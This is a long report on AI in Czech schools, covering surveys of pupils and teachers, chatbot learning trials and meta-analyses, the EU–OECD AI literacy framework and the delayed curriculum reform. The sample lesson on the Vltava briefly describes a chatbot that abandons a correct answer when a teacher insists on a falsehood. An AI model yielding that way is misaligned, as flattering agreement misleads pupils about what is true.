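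The figure has since been reported abroad. An international report on the same project, by Stoilova (2026), covers 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries. In its coverage of the project, the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore put the Czech Republic first in Europe at "almost 100%", ahead of Austria at 94%. This ranking is poor evidence that Czech children are among the heaviest users, though they may well be. The figures for particular activities, such as essays, are much more useful.

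Three-quarters of secondary school pupils use AI every day, according to Masaryk University's *Tři čtvrtiny středoškoláků používají AI denně* (2026), an announcement of a separate study. This can be consistent with the CVVM survey, in which only 45% of people aged 15 to 29 used AI daily, because 15- to 19-year-olds make up roughly a third of that age group. If 75% of them used AI every day, about 30% of people in their twenties would have to do so to produce the 45% average, which is almost exactly the share CVVM found among people in their thirties. School would be the obvious reason for the higher use among teenagers.

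Pupils share some of the adults' concern. Teenagers interviewed by Masaryk University researchers repeatedly said that relying too much on AI could weaken their own thinking. One 13-year-old boy feared that schools would turn out pupils who can do little more than type a prompt. The interviews show that this worry isn't limited to older people who dislike new technology, but there were only sixteen, twelve of them with boys, so they can't show how common it is.

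### Whether schools reject AI

NPI ČR reports that only two of the participating schools whose heads had come across AI had banned it. The survey attracted the more digitally active schools, but even if bans were ten times as common elsewhere, fewer than one school in fifty would have one. Režná therefore misdescribed school policy in suggesting that young adults may have picked up a negative attitude from schools that mostly disapprove of AI or forbid it.

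In most schools, though, teachers decide whether pupils may use AI, and the share who allow it varies by type of school. At gymnázia and secondary vocational schools, 73% of teachers let pupils use AI at least sometimes, up 8 percentage points from a year before. At basic schools only 43% did, down about 4 points.

A teacher who doesn't allow pupils to use AI may not disapprove of it. Teachers consider the fifth and sixth years of basic school, when pupils are about 10 to 12, the right time to start working with AI systematically, so a teacher who doesn't allow it for seven-year-olds may have no objection to it for older children. Some schools also lack tablets or a good connection, and 16% of basic schools ban pupils' own devices from the building. Only 16% of teachers said the fear that using AI amounts to cheating held them back in lessons. This is the survey's closest measure of disapproval,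 and it is far short of a majority.

Režná's remark may still match what many young people remember. If a secondary school pupil has perhaps ten teachers, and 73% of teachers allow AI, each deciding independently, then about 96% of pupils would have at least one teacher who doesn't allow it. One strict teacher can leave a stronger impression than several permissive ones. This would also help explain why about a third of pupils told STEM that teachers discouraged or forbade the use of AI, although almost no school had banned it at the time.

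Many pupils may not know which uses of AI are allowed. In the Masaryk University interviews, teenagers understood that they must not hand in a text written entirely by AI, but were unsure whether they could use it for help. One boy said of a teacher that "she didn't ban it, but she didn't officially allow it either". Young people who spent their school years guessing what would get them into trouble could easily form a poor opinion of AI in education, even though their schools never opposed it.

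When respondents left school also matters. A 22-year-old in the NMS survey would typically have finished secondary school in 2023, when fewer than a third of teachers at basic schools and gymnázia used AI themselves. An 18-year-old spent the past year in a school where most teachers allowed it. Režná's explanation fits the 22-year-old better than the 18-year-old, and NMS could check it by splitting Generation Z into those who left school before and after about 2024.

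### Are Czechs unusual?

In the nine countries that CEDMO covered, an average of 41% of people had positive expectations of AI in everyday life and 28% had negative ones. Czechs were slightly more pessimistic, at 38% and 30%. Slovenes were the most positive, at 49%, followed by Estonians at 47%. In Finland and France, pessimists slightly outnumbered optimists. The Czech result is practically the same as those for Slovakia (40% positive) and Germany (39%), since each country's figure has a margin of error of a little over two points.

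Czechs stand out more for their lack of enthusiasm. Only 30% found AI exciting, the same share as in Slovakia, compared with 62% of Estonians. Thirty-two percent of Czechs and 45% of Estonians thought AI has a positive effect on people's wellbeing. This outlook could easily produce the mood that Respekt described as resignation. But the CEDMO questions were about AI in general, and Estonians could be as worried about their schools as Czechs are.

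American surveys address the subject more directly. In an NPR/Ipsos poll, a majority of schoolteachers worried that AI was "making it harder for students to learn to think for themselves" (Gaines, 2026, *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet*). Many of the same teachers were using AI to save time. CVVM found the same combination among regular users in Czechia, although the two countries' schools are very different. The American poll also gives some idea of what Czech teachers might say if asked about pupils' thinking instead of the quality of lessons. Prothero (2025) reported that American adults had also become more sceptical about AI in schools.

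Czech teachers' use of AI is not exceptional either. More than 80% of 1,000 Austrian teachers used it in their everyday school work, according to ДУМА's *Над 80% от преподавателите в Австрия използват изкуствен интелект при училищни дейности* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper's report on a survey published in November 2026. They used it most to prepare materials, look up and process information, and plan lessons. The Austrian figure is about a year newer than the Czech one, so Czech teachers may have been slightly ahead, or the Czech sample may have included more enthusiasts.

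*Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Stanford University's AI Index, that four in five American students use AI for schoolwork and that half of American schools have no policy on it. The 6% in the title has no Czech counterpart, because the Czech institute asked heads how their school handles AI, not teachers whether the rules are clear. But 61% of Czech schools leave the rules to each teacher and another 8% had not dealt with AI at all, so a Czech pupil is at least as likely as an American one to attend a school without common rules.

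## Whether AI makes pupils learn less

Nearly half of NMS's respondents expected AI to harm the quality of education. Researchers can test only part of what "quality" might mean, including whether pupils who use AI end up knowing less. They have run dozens of experiments on this question since ChatGPT appeared. Some found that pupils learned less, others found that they learned more, and several found no clear effect. The results depend a lot on whether the AI did the pupils' work or helped them do it.

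### How the same chatbot can help or harm

Pupils learn to solve equations largely by solving them and finding out where they went wrong. A pupil who asks a chatbot for the answer finishes the exercise, often with a better mark, but misses the practice it was meant to provide. If the chatbot only gives a hint, the pupil still does the work. A chatbot can also correct a mistake within seconds, while a teacher with thirty exercise books to mark may need a week.

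*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes the same trade-off for essays. Students learn by reading and writing about a topic, and the writing also produces the essay that is marked. Before chatbots, even students who cared only about grades had to learn something to get good ones. If AI explains the difficult passages, students learn more from an hour of reading. If AI writes the essay, their effort no longer affects the mark, so they have less reason to read or write.

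Homework marks can't show whether AI helped a pupil learn, because a pupil it tutored well and one who copied from it may both hand in excellent work. A test taken without AI can distinguish the two. Researchers also need to assign pupils at random to use AI or to a comparison group without it. If pupils choose for themselves, those who use AI may already differ from the rest in motivation or knowledge.

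### A mathematics trial in Turkey

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly a thousand pupils at a large Turkish secondary school in autumn 2023. Some classes practised with a plain chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. Others used a version that had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints without giving away the answer. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The control classes had only their notes and textbooks.

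The first version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils worked through practice problems and then sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems. On a scale of 0 to 100, the control classes averaged 28 on the practice problems. Pupils using the plain chatbot scored 14 points higher, and those using the hint-giving one scored 36 points higher. In the exam, the control classes averaged 32. Pupils who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 5 points lower, while those who had received hints scored about the same as the control classes.

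The paper's summary gives the loss as 17%, because 5.4 points is 17% of 32, which makes the same result sound larger. The hints more than doubled the practice marks, but they only prevented the loss and did not produce a gain. Judged by practice marks alone, both chatbots would have seemed very successful.

The plain chatbot could have harmed pupils' learning by misleading them with wrong answers or by giving them answers they didn't have to work for. Pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers asked it that, it was right only 51% of the time. Its reasoning errors greatly lowered practice marks but had almost no further effect on marks for the matching exam questions. Bastani and colleagues therefore think the main problem was that pupils used it as a "crutch".

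Pupils with the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those with the hints thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without them. This is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask pupils, or teachers who watch them work, whether AI helps.

The control classes had no laptops, but laptops alone are unlikely to explain the loss, since the pupils who received hints had them too. The practice marks counted towards pupils' final grades, which gave them a reason to ask for answers, as marked homework often does. The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial didn't measure how much pupils remembered a month later.

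### How to read an effect size

Trials use different tests, so researchers convert their results into a common unit by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread around the average:

effect size = (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

In the Turkish exam, the difference was −5.4 points and the standard deviation was 27.7, so the effect size was −0.19. If scores follow a bell curve, a pupil who would have ranked 50th from the bottom out of 100 would drop to about 42nd.

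The Turkish pupils' loss from using the chatbot was 0.19, which is small by the common convention that 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. But few things that schools try have large effects. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomised trials in education in which the median effect was 0.10, so the loss is about twice the size of the gain from a typical school programme. The pupils used the chatbot in four sessions, on material that made up about 15% of the term's mathematics, and the loss applies only to what they practised there.

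The estimated effect of the hint-giving chatbot was −0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.09. The chatbot may have helped or harmed pupils slightly, but the trial makes a large effect in either direction unlikely.

### Trials that found gains

At Harvard University, Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with physics classes in which students first try problems together and the lecturer then comments on their attempts, a format that usually works well. KQED, an American public broadcaster, reported that the students with the tutor worked on the same activities and that Kestin had given the tutor the feedback notes for the class. The tutor had instructions to make students think and try for themselves before it revealed an answer.

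*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) reports that students learned more in the sessions with the AI tutor. It describes the trial as a crossover study, meaning that the groups swapped methods partway through. The gain is impressive because the tutor was compared with a good class rather than a textbook. However, the gain was immediate and the students attended one of the most selective universities in the world, so the result is weak evidence of how a chatbot at home affects a 13-year-old's learning.

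The World Bank's trial in Nigeria is closer to ordinary schooling. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, describes an after-school programme in Edo State in which first-year senior secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot powered by GPT-4, for six weeks. Teachers guided the sessions. The main result was a gain of 0.31 standard deviations.

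The test behind that figure also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, according to a conference summary of *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. Pupils should learn about AI from using a chatbot for six weeks, so this part of the gain is not evidence that their English improved. Contractor and Reyes, who count 759 pupils in the trial, report a gain of 0.24 on English skills alone and 0.21 on the school's regular end-of-term exam. The exam result is the most convincing of the three because the exam was not designed around the programme. But if the control pupils went home after school, some of the gain may come from extra English lessons rather than from AI.

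Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) avoids that problem, because the AI sessions replaced ordinary mathematics lessons. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes, chosen at random, used Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons. Guided Learning is a mode of Google's chatbot Gemini that asks questions to lead users towards an answer. The teacher introduced each topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with the chatbot, and the teacher then led a class discussion.

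After eight weeks, the pupils with AI were 0.26 standard deviations ahead on an unassisted test, with a 95% range from 0.03 to 0.49. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, but it bases this on a typical year in poorer countries, where pupils advance by only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations. The result therefore does not imply that Czech pupils would gain a year's progress from eight weeks of Gemini.

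Google tested its own product, which is a reason for caution. However, an outside organisation designed and ran the tests without knowing which pupils had used AI, and Google had registered its analysis plan beforehand. The final comparison covers 1,423 pupils, with about a fifth of those enrolled missing.

The conversations help explain why the result differs from the one in Turkey. Pupils mainly sought answers in only 5% of them, and only 2% of Gemini's messages gave a solution directly. Pupils also shared a screen with a classmate and followed a planned lesson with the teacher in the room. Google itself describes the teachers' role as essential, so the result is evidence for this way of teaching with AI more than for Gemini.

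Pupils who started one standard deviation above the average in mathematics gained about 0.45, while those who started one standard deviation below it gained only about 0.06. If the same pattern held in Czech schools, AI could raise the average while leaving weaker pupils further behind.

### When students decide how to use it

Few pupils at home have a lesson plan or a chatbot that withholds answers. The trial by Contractor and Reyes comes closer to this by giving students ordinary ChatGPT and letting them decide how to use it. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half of them could use AI, with access assigned at random by computer lab.

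The students with AI learned more than the others. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, they scored 0.28 standard deviations higher, or about a third of a question on a five-question test. Cheating may explain some of this gain, because more of the students with AI broke the rules during that test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the violations account for roughly a fifth of it. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group was still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, though chance alone could produce a gap that large about 7 times in 100.

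Most students used the chatbot to explain things. Those who used it only for explanations did better than the control group on both tests. Those who had it write for them handed in much better essays, by 1.5 standard deviations, but a week later they wrote slightly worse ones than students who had never had AI. This fits the idea that copying raises the mark without adding knowledge, but only about six students used AI solely to write for them. Because they chose to use it this way, they may have been less interested in the topic from the start.

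The time limit also matters because students with AI couldn't leave early, so they used the time they saved on writing to read and search. A pupil at home can stop working instead. Contractor and Reyes point this out and do not conclude that AI will raise learning overall.

They also compare their result with 14 other experiments. In each one, students were tested without AI, and a control group never used it. The table shows some of these experiments beside the trials already described. Students in Berlin studied economics with a tutor based on their textbook, those in Munich solved a programming exercise, and those in Nottingham learned some Esperanto.

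| Trial | Students | Use of AI | Effect on an unassisted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 839 secondary pupils, including the control group | Plain chatbot | −0.19 |
| Turkey | The same trial | Chatbot that gives hints | −0.01 |
| Nigeria | 759 secondary pupils | After-school sessions guided by teachers | +0.21 (school exam) |
| Sierra Leone | 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8 | Lessons led by teachers | +0.26 |
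| Middlebury | 211 undergraduates | ChatGPT, used freely | +0.28, then +0.21 after a week |
| Berlin | 334 university students | Tutor available throughout | +0.34 |
| Munich | 275 university students | ChatGPT, used freely | −0.01 |
| Nottingham | 572 university students | ChatGPT, used freely | +0.04 |

Restrictions don't always help students learn. In Munich, a tutor designed to support learning did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. In Nottingham, students given advice on how to learn with AI scored no higher than those given none. In Berlin, students who had to read alone for ten minutes before using an AI tutor gained less than those who had it from the start. Still, in four of the six experiments that Contractor and Reyes found on this point, students learned more when researchers steered them towards using AI as a tutor.

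### The study behind the word "tragic"

In 2026 the news site Seznam Zprávy published an article by Pavel Kasík whose title called AI's effect on pupils' results "tragic". Nič (2026), in *Je dopad AI na žáky tragický?* ("Is AI's effect on pupils tragic?"), replied that the word was an exaggeration when so little is known. For the reply, language models searched over 12,000 records and selected 1,320 studies on AI and learning, but they opened the full text of only about thirty of the most important ones.

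Kasík's article relied on a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues about 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12. The economists followed pupils in one district over 30 school months and compared changes among those who started using AI with changes among those who didn't. As Nič reports, homework marks rose by almost a fifth in the first half-year of use, and the average time between opening an assignment and handing it in fell from 64 to 45 minutes. But results in monthly tests without aids fell by a fifth. Pupils who had started using AI at least two years before the entrance exam for upper secondary school did almost a quarter worse in that exam.

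These are large losses among children of the age that Czech parents worry about, and they built up over a much longer period than any of the experiments covered. But pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI. A pupil who is losing interest in school may start using a chatbot and also do worse in tests, and the worse results would then be wrongly attributed to the chatbot. Comparing changes rather than levels removes constant differences between pupils, but not differences that arise at the same time as the AI use.

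Contractor and Reyes report that the loss in learning was concentrated among pupils who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who spent as long on it as other pupils scored just as well in exams. This supports the explanation that pupils learned less because they worked less. If using AI were harmful in itself, the slower users should have lost something too. However, the fastest finishers may also be the pupils who care least.

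The best pupils lost the most in China and gained the most in Sierra Leone. Both results make sense if good pupils get more out of any serious work, because they would then gain more when AI adds to that work and lose more when AI replaces it.

Some experimental evidence supports a wider effect on effort. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people did better at mathematics and reading with AI, but then gave up sooner and did worse on tasks without it. This is similar to what most Czechs told CVVM they expected, that AI would weaken thinking, but the experiments found the effect on the next task and it may not last.

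### What the pooled studies add

A meta-analysis combines many studies into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In this field, the averages range from almost zero to one of the largest effects in education research.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Average effect | Where a middle-ranking pupil (50th of 100) would end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* | 52, on academic achievement | 1.19 | 88th |
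| *Are We Overestimating the Power of Generative AI?* | 56, on student learning | 0.69 | 76th |
| Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026), in *LLAMA LIMA* | 37, on mathematics | 0.52 | 70th |
| Contractor and Reyes | 14, with unassisted tests only | 0.19 | 58th |
| An analysis cited by Nič, corrected for publication bias | 49, on science, technology and mathematics | 0.08 | 53rd |

Contractor and Reyes's stricter rules for including studies explain part of the gap. They accepted only randomised experiments with a test taken without AI. *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* also included studies without random assignment and counted grades as a measure of achievement. Some grades include homework, which pupils may have done with AI, so an average effect that includes grades can reflect better homework rather than more learning.

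Publication bias can explain more of it. Researchers and journals are keener to publish statistically significant results, and in small studies only large effects are significant. With 25 pupils in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.55 standard deviations. If AI really adds 0.1, most such trials will find nothing significant, and many will go unpublished. A few will find 0.55 or more by luck and get published. Averaging the published trials would then give a figure at least five times too high. With 400 pupils in each group, the threshold falls to about 0.14, so large trials distort the average much less.

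To correct for this, analysts check whether small studies report larger effects than large ones and, if so, estimate the average without the excess. A correction of this kind reduced the average effect in the 49 studies that Nič cites to only 0.08. *Are We Overestimating the Power of Generative AI?* covers 5,215 people in 56 studies, an average of about 93 per study, which is few enough for chance to affect the results a great deal.

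But Strohmaier and colleagues looked for bias in studies on mathematics and found no evidence of it. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, also found no evidence of bias. The average effect on learning that it reports stayed between 0.06 and 0.21 whichever single study the researchers left out. So readers can't correct for bias by reducing every positive result by the same amount.

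The most embarrassing case was a 2025 meta-analysis by Wang and Fan, one of the most cited on ChatGPT and learning, which reported large benefits. Strohmaier and colleagues recount that other researchers reanalysed the data within six days and found substantial publication bias, but their reanalysis attracted far less attention. The journal retracted the paper in April 2026, almost a year later. An audit of 14 published meta-analyses on AI in education then found serious problems in all of them.

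Strohmaier and colleagues try to do better by updating their analysis every two months and removing studies that turn out to be unsound. Their average effect fell from 0.57 to 0.52 in the November 2026 version. They found larger effects where AI supplemented a teacher's instruction than where AI replaced it, which agrees with the trial in Sierra Leone.

Something similar happened with human tutors. In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that tutoring could raise results by two standard deviations, as Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* recounts. He based this on three-week experiments that tested pupils on exactly what the tutors had taught. A review of 96 randomised trials of real tutoring programmes later put the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, according to Nič. Tutoring still helps, but only about a fifth as much as Bloom thought. The highest averages for AI will probably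 shrink too, and 0.1 to 0.3 seems a reasonable guess for well-designed use.

Even a perfectly accurate average of the trial results would not answer the question that NMS asked, because researchers mostly test uses of AI that they hope will work, under supervision, for a few weeks. Nobody runs experiments on bored teenagers copying book reports from AI late at night. The trials show that AI can help pupils learn, but not that it does so on average in everyday use.

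### What PISA and Czech national tests can show

National test results cover real pupils. The best known come from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The Czech School Inspectorate runs PISA in Czechia and also runs its own tests. Both kinds of test can show whether pupils know more or less than earlier pupils did. Pupils take them without a chatbot, so the results measure what they can do alone.

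Any change in PISA results between 2022 and 2025 may not be due to ChatGPT, which appeared between the two rounds, because a lot else changed. Czech schools were still recovering from the pandemic closures in 2022, and they have since taken in many Ukrainian pupils and introduced a new computing curriculum. Average mathematics scores in developed countries fell by about 15 points between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

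Such changes could easily hide AI's effect. If half of pupils used AI in a way that lowered their scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the national average would fall by 0.1, or about 10 points on the PISA scale. A recovery from the pandemic could offset a fall of that size, and an unrelated problem could cause one. Comparing users with non-users within the same round wouldn't isolate AI's effect either, because weaker pupils or richer ones may use AI more.

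*Faster Completion, Less Learning* tries to separate the effect of AI from that of the pandemic. Using millions of records from a commercial mathematics platform, up to eleven quarters after ChatGPT's launch, it compares problems that a chatbot can easily solve with problems that are harder to hand over to one. The pandemic should affect both kinds of problem, while AI should mainly affect the first. The paper also compares supervised with unsupervised work. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. FutureEd, an American education think tank, notes that this is a single working paper and doesn't settle how much harm AI is doing.

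The Czech School Inspectorate could make a similar comparison with its own tests. If AI caused a decline, results should fall more in skills that pupils practise mainly at home, such as writing longer texts, than in those they practise under a teacher's supervision. Such a pattern would not prove that AI was the cause, but it would be much better evidence than an overall fall in results after 2022.

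### What nobody has tested yet

Most of the experiments lasted between half an hour and eight weeks. Small losses could add up over nine years of basic school, or pupils and teachers could learn to avoid them. The Chinese data suggest that the harm grows with time, but no randomised trial has followed pupils for a full school year.

The studies include almost no young children. The pupils in Sierra Leone were at least 13, and those in Turkey were older. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 experiments, in which the youngest participants were 10-year-olds in a programming study of 69 people. Strohmaier and colleagues found somewhat larger benefits in primary schools, though the evidence for this was moderate. None of these studies shows what happens when seven-year-olds who are learning to write can have AI write for them.

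None of the trials above took place in Czechia. The closest conditions are probably in Britain, where *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) compared a human-supervised AI tutor with written hints and with a human tutor, among 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools. This can show whether an AI tutor matches other kinds of help, but few Czech pupils have a person checking what their chatbot writes. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), another British study, notes that evidence from ordinary conditions in school science is still sparse.

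The tools are also old. GPT-4 gave the Turkish pupils a wrong answer about half the time, which current models would rarely do with school mathematics. A better chatbot could be a better tutor, but it is also a more reliable source of answers to copy. Better answers alone don't seem to make pupils learn more. On problems where the plain chatbot made no mistakes, it raised the Turkish pupils' practice marks by about 36 points, but their exam marks were still slightly lower than without AI, though the difference could be due to chance. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference between the results of older and newer models.

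### Which uses are worth worrying about

The evidence is most worrying for homework that pupils do alone and can hand over completely to a chatbot. The Turkish experiment, the Chinese data and the study of the mathematics platform differ in method, but all suggest that pupils learn less in such cases. Many Czech pupils already use AI for written schoolwork, so they have plenty of opportunity to hand over their homework in this way. The pessimists in the NMS survey therefore have a good case about this kind of homework.

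Asking a chatbot to explain something looks much safer. At Middlebury, students who used it this way did better than those without AI, and other studies found that people who ask for hints learn more than people who ask for answers. Summaries are harder to judge because they can help a pupil through a difficult chapter or let them avoid reading the book.

There is little evidence that pupils learn less when a teacher plans a lesson with AI and stays in charge of it. So the teachers who told NPI ČR they rarely saw harm in their own lessons may be right.

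Teachers' own use of AI deserves more attention than it gets. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft paper, describes a trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Sungu, who led the trial after working on the earlier Turkish experiment, suspects that some teachers let AI produce lesson plans and homework with very little input of their own, and that the results are not good enough, according to FutureEd. Czech teachers use AI most for preparing lessons, but neither NMS nor most research on pupils has examined whether this improves the lessons.

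## What teaching children to work with AI involves

The 61% of NMS's respondents who want schools to teach pupils to work with AI may have pictured different kinds of lessons. A school can teach how AI works, for example why a chatbot can state something false in perfect grammar. It can let pupils practise using a chatbot and checking its answers. It can also use AI to teach another subject, as schools in Sierra Leone did with Gemini in mathematics.

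Pupils can learn how AI works without using a computer, but to practise checking a chatbot's answers they need access to one and enough knowledge of the subject to notice mistakes. A mathematics lesson that uses a chatbot may teach them a lot of mathematics without teaching them anything about chatbots. The survey question, as Respekt reports it, best fits practice in using AI.

The demand extends beyond the Czech Republic. The OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026) cites a 2025 Eurobarometer survey in which 63% of respondents agreed that everyone will need AI literacy by 2030.

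### The parts of AI literacy

AI literacy means knowing roughly how AI works and being able to use it and judge its output. On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD, the organisation behind the PISA tests, presented the final version of their joint AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. The OECD and the European Union distinguish AI literacy from the ability to use AI tools, and add that using the tools does not by itself produce it. A teenager who has written twenty essays with ChatGPT may therefore still have very little AI literacy.

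The AILit Framework, as its publishers call it, contains 19 competences in four groups.

| Group | Competences | What pupils learn | Example of an activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage with AI | 7 | To recognise AI, explain how it works and judge its output | Sort household devices and apps by whether they use AI |
| Create with AI | 4 | To develop ideas with AI and respect other people's work | Think of ideas alone, then compare them with AI's suggestions |
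| Manage AI | 4 | To decide which parts of a task AI should do | Walk to the corner of the room marked "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure" |
| Shape AI | 4 | To examine how AI systems are designed and suggest improvements | Choose the data for training a tool that sorts recycling |

Each competence has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level. Beginners learn to judge AI output by comparing a chatbot's solution to a mathematics problem with the method their teacher showed them. Intermediate pupils check a chatbot's restaurant tips for their home town against other sources. Advanced pupils verify several AI-written accounts of a historical event and argue for the one they would use in a report.

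The Commission and the OECD published a draft in May 2025 and received comments from more than 2,000 people in over 100 countries, according to *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026). Teachers and others asked for material they could use in existing lessons rather than another school subject. The final version added the three levels and activities that need no AI tools, and it puts more weight on deciding when not to use AI.

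The framework covers much more than chatbots, including how AI picks the videos pupils see, how much energy it uses and whose work it may copy. Many of the Czechs who answered yes in the NMS survey probably had a narrower idea of AI lessons. Schools don't have to teach all of this, since the framework is not binding and the OECD and the European Union expect users to adapt it.

### One lesson, step by step

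Suppose a class of 11- and 12-year-olds is studying Czech rivers and has 45 minutes to practise accepting, revising or rejecting what a chatbot writes. Only the teacher operates the chatbot, on a projected screen, so the pupils need no accounts.

The pupils first write down what they know about the Vltava. They then suggest questions, and the teacher types a vague one ("Tell us about the Vltava") and a precise one that asks for its length, its source and the towns on it. The class compares the two answers, and the answer to the precise question usually contains more statements that pupils can check.

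A current chatbot would probably describe such a well-known river correctly, so the teacher also hands out a printed answer with deliberate mistakes. In pairs, the pupils split this answer into separate claims and check each one in an atlas or encyclopedia.

| Claim in the printed answer | What the pupils find | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The Vltava is the longest Czech river, at about 430 km | The encyclopedia agrees | Accept |
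| It rises in the Krkonoše mountains | It rises in the Šumava; the Elbe rises in the Krkonoše | Revise |
| It flows through Český Krumlov, Plzeň and Prague | Plzeň is not on the Vltava, but České Budějovice is | Revise |
| It is the most beautiful river in Europe | No source can settle this | Reject |

The teacher then enters the faulty text and the pupils' corrections into the chatbot and asks for a new version, which the class checks again. Next, the teacher disputes a correct statement by insisting that the Vltava flows into the Danube. If the chatbot apologises and changes its answer, the pupils see that its agreement doesn't show a claim is true. They still need the atlas to find out who is right if the chatbot keeps its original answer.

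At the end, with the screen off, each pupil writes four sentences about the river from their own notes and names a source for each. This matters because the evidence on learning shows that pupils can produce good work with a chatbot and remember little of it.

The class spends most of the lesson on four claims, so it covers less geography than usual. Checking the printed answer is also easier than checking one in real life, because the pupils know it contains mistakes. A few weeks later, the teacher could hand out another faulty answer without a warning and see who checks it.

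### From the state to the classroom

The Czech state issues a framework curriculum but does not prescribe lessons like this one. Each school writes its own teaching programme from the framework, and teachers decide how to carry it out. Since 2005 the framework has described what pupils should encounter at each stage of school and what they should know by the end of it, without fixing the content of each year (Týden, *Druhý cizí jazyk bude v ZŠ povinně volitelný, nikoliv povinný, rozhodl Plaga*, 2026). Two schools can therefore follow the same framework but teach about AI at different ages, or one may teach very little about it.

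A January 2021 revision to the rules that basic schools follow introduced new computing lessons, meant to develop computational thinking, and made digital competence a goal that teachers can pursue in every subject, according to the Národní pedagogický institut ČR (NPI). The changes became compulsory in the first five years of school in September 2023 and in the remaining four in September 2024, according to *Jak na ICT revize u vás ve škole*, a leaflet for schools.

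A ministry summary, *Inovace v kontextu digitalizace* (2025), gives two main kinds of reason for the revision. One is that pupils need to find their way safely in a digital world, at work and in private life. The other is that learning with digital technology is more effective and more motivating. The chatbot trials support the second reason only under certain conditions, but the first doesn't depend on their results.

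The revision predates ChatGPT by almost two years, but its aims are broad enough to include chatbots, because digital competence means using technology safely, confidently, critically and creatively. A teacher could give the lesson on the Vltava under the present rules. The national requirements for vocational programmes that lead to a trade certificate already go further and include the ability to use AI tools among the skills expected of graduates.

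### The postponed reform

The ministry is also preparing a much larger revision of the whole framework for basic schools. Mikuláš Bek, then education minister, approved it at the end of 2024. Schools could adopt it voluntarily from September 2025, and all were due to start using it in the first and sixth years from September 2027. Robert Plaga, the current minister, moved the compulsory start to September 2028.

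Plaga's reason was that the reform was not ready, according to *Hrozí reformě výuky další odklad* (Hronová, 2026). In a letter to head teachers in June 2026, reported by Týden, he called the text too complicated, cumbersome and hard to put into practice. The two main changes announced in the letter are that English will no longer be compulsory from the first year and that pupils will be able to choose another subject instead of a second foreign language.

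AI was not the reported reason for the delay, but the delay means the new curriculum's final requirements on AI are still unsettled. The ministry plans to simplify the text and, in spring 2027, add recommended subject matter. That addition may matter more than the general aims to a teacher planning AI lessons.

Pelánek (2026), in *Očekávané výsledky učení v revidovaných RVP*, found that the learning outcomes in the revised curriculum are inconsistent and ambiguous, and that many of them cannot be measured. Pelánek warns that schools may end up working with them only on paper. This could easily happen with AI. A school could meet an outcome such as "the pupil critically evaluates AI output" with a five-minute discussion of fake pictures. A more specific outcome, such as "the pupil finds two of three planted mistakes and names a source for each correction", would be harder to fake.

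In September 2026 Hronová raised the possibility of a further postponement. Plaga had promised that schools would use the extra year to prepare, but the ministry had again delayed the materials they needed. One reason was that the key team working on the materials had broken up, and the new head of NPI first had to stabilise the staff.

The reform itself has not been postponed again. As of early December, its compulsory start is still September 2028 and the ministry does not plan to move it, according to Novinky's *Reforma výuky stále nemá definitivní podobu. Školy jsou v nejistotě*. But the reform still has no final form, and many heads are waiting for the model school programmes, which will show what teaching could look like in practice. In June Plaga promised a new version of them for this winter, but the ministry has since moved it to the second half of the school year. That half begins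 in February, so schools will have at most 19 months to write their own programmes.

The reform will probably come too late for children who are 11 or 12 now. A pupil who entered the sixth year in September 2026 will be in the eighth when the new curriculum becomes compulsory for sixth-year pupils. Unless the school adopts it early, that pupil's lessons about AI will depend on the present rules and on individual teachers.

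### What schools can go by now

NPI set up an expert group on AI in spring 2023, and its advice is split into separate sections for heads, teachers, pupils and parents. Hospodářské noviny's *Zpátky do školy* (2026) prints the seven recommendations for teachers. They include teaching pupils to ask questions, look for mistakes and verify sources. Pupils should say when they have used AI, and nobody should enter personal or sensitive data into AI tools. Teachers should also make sure AI doesn't widen the gaps between pupils.

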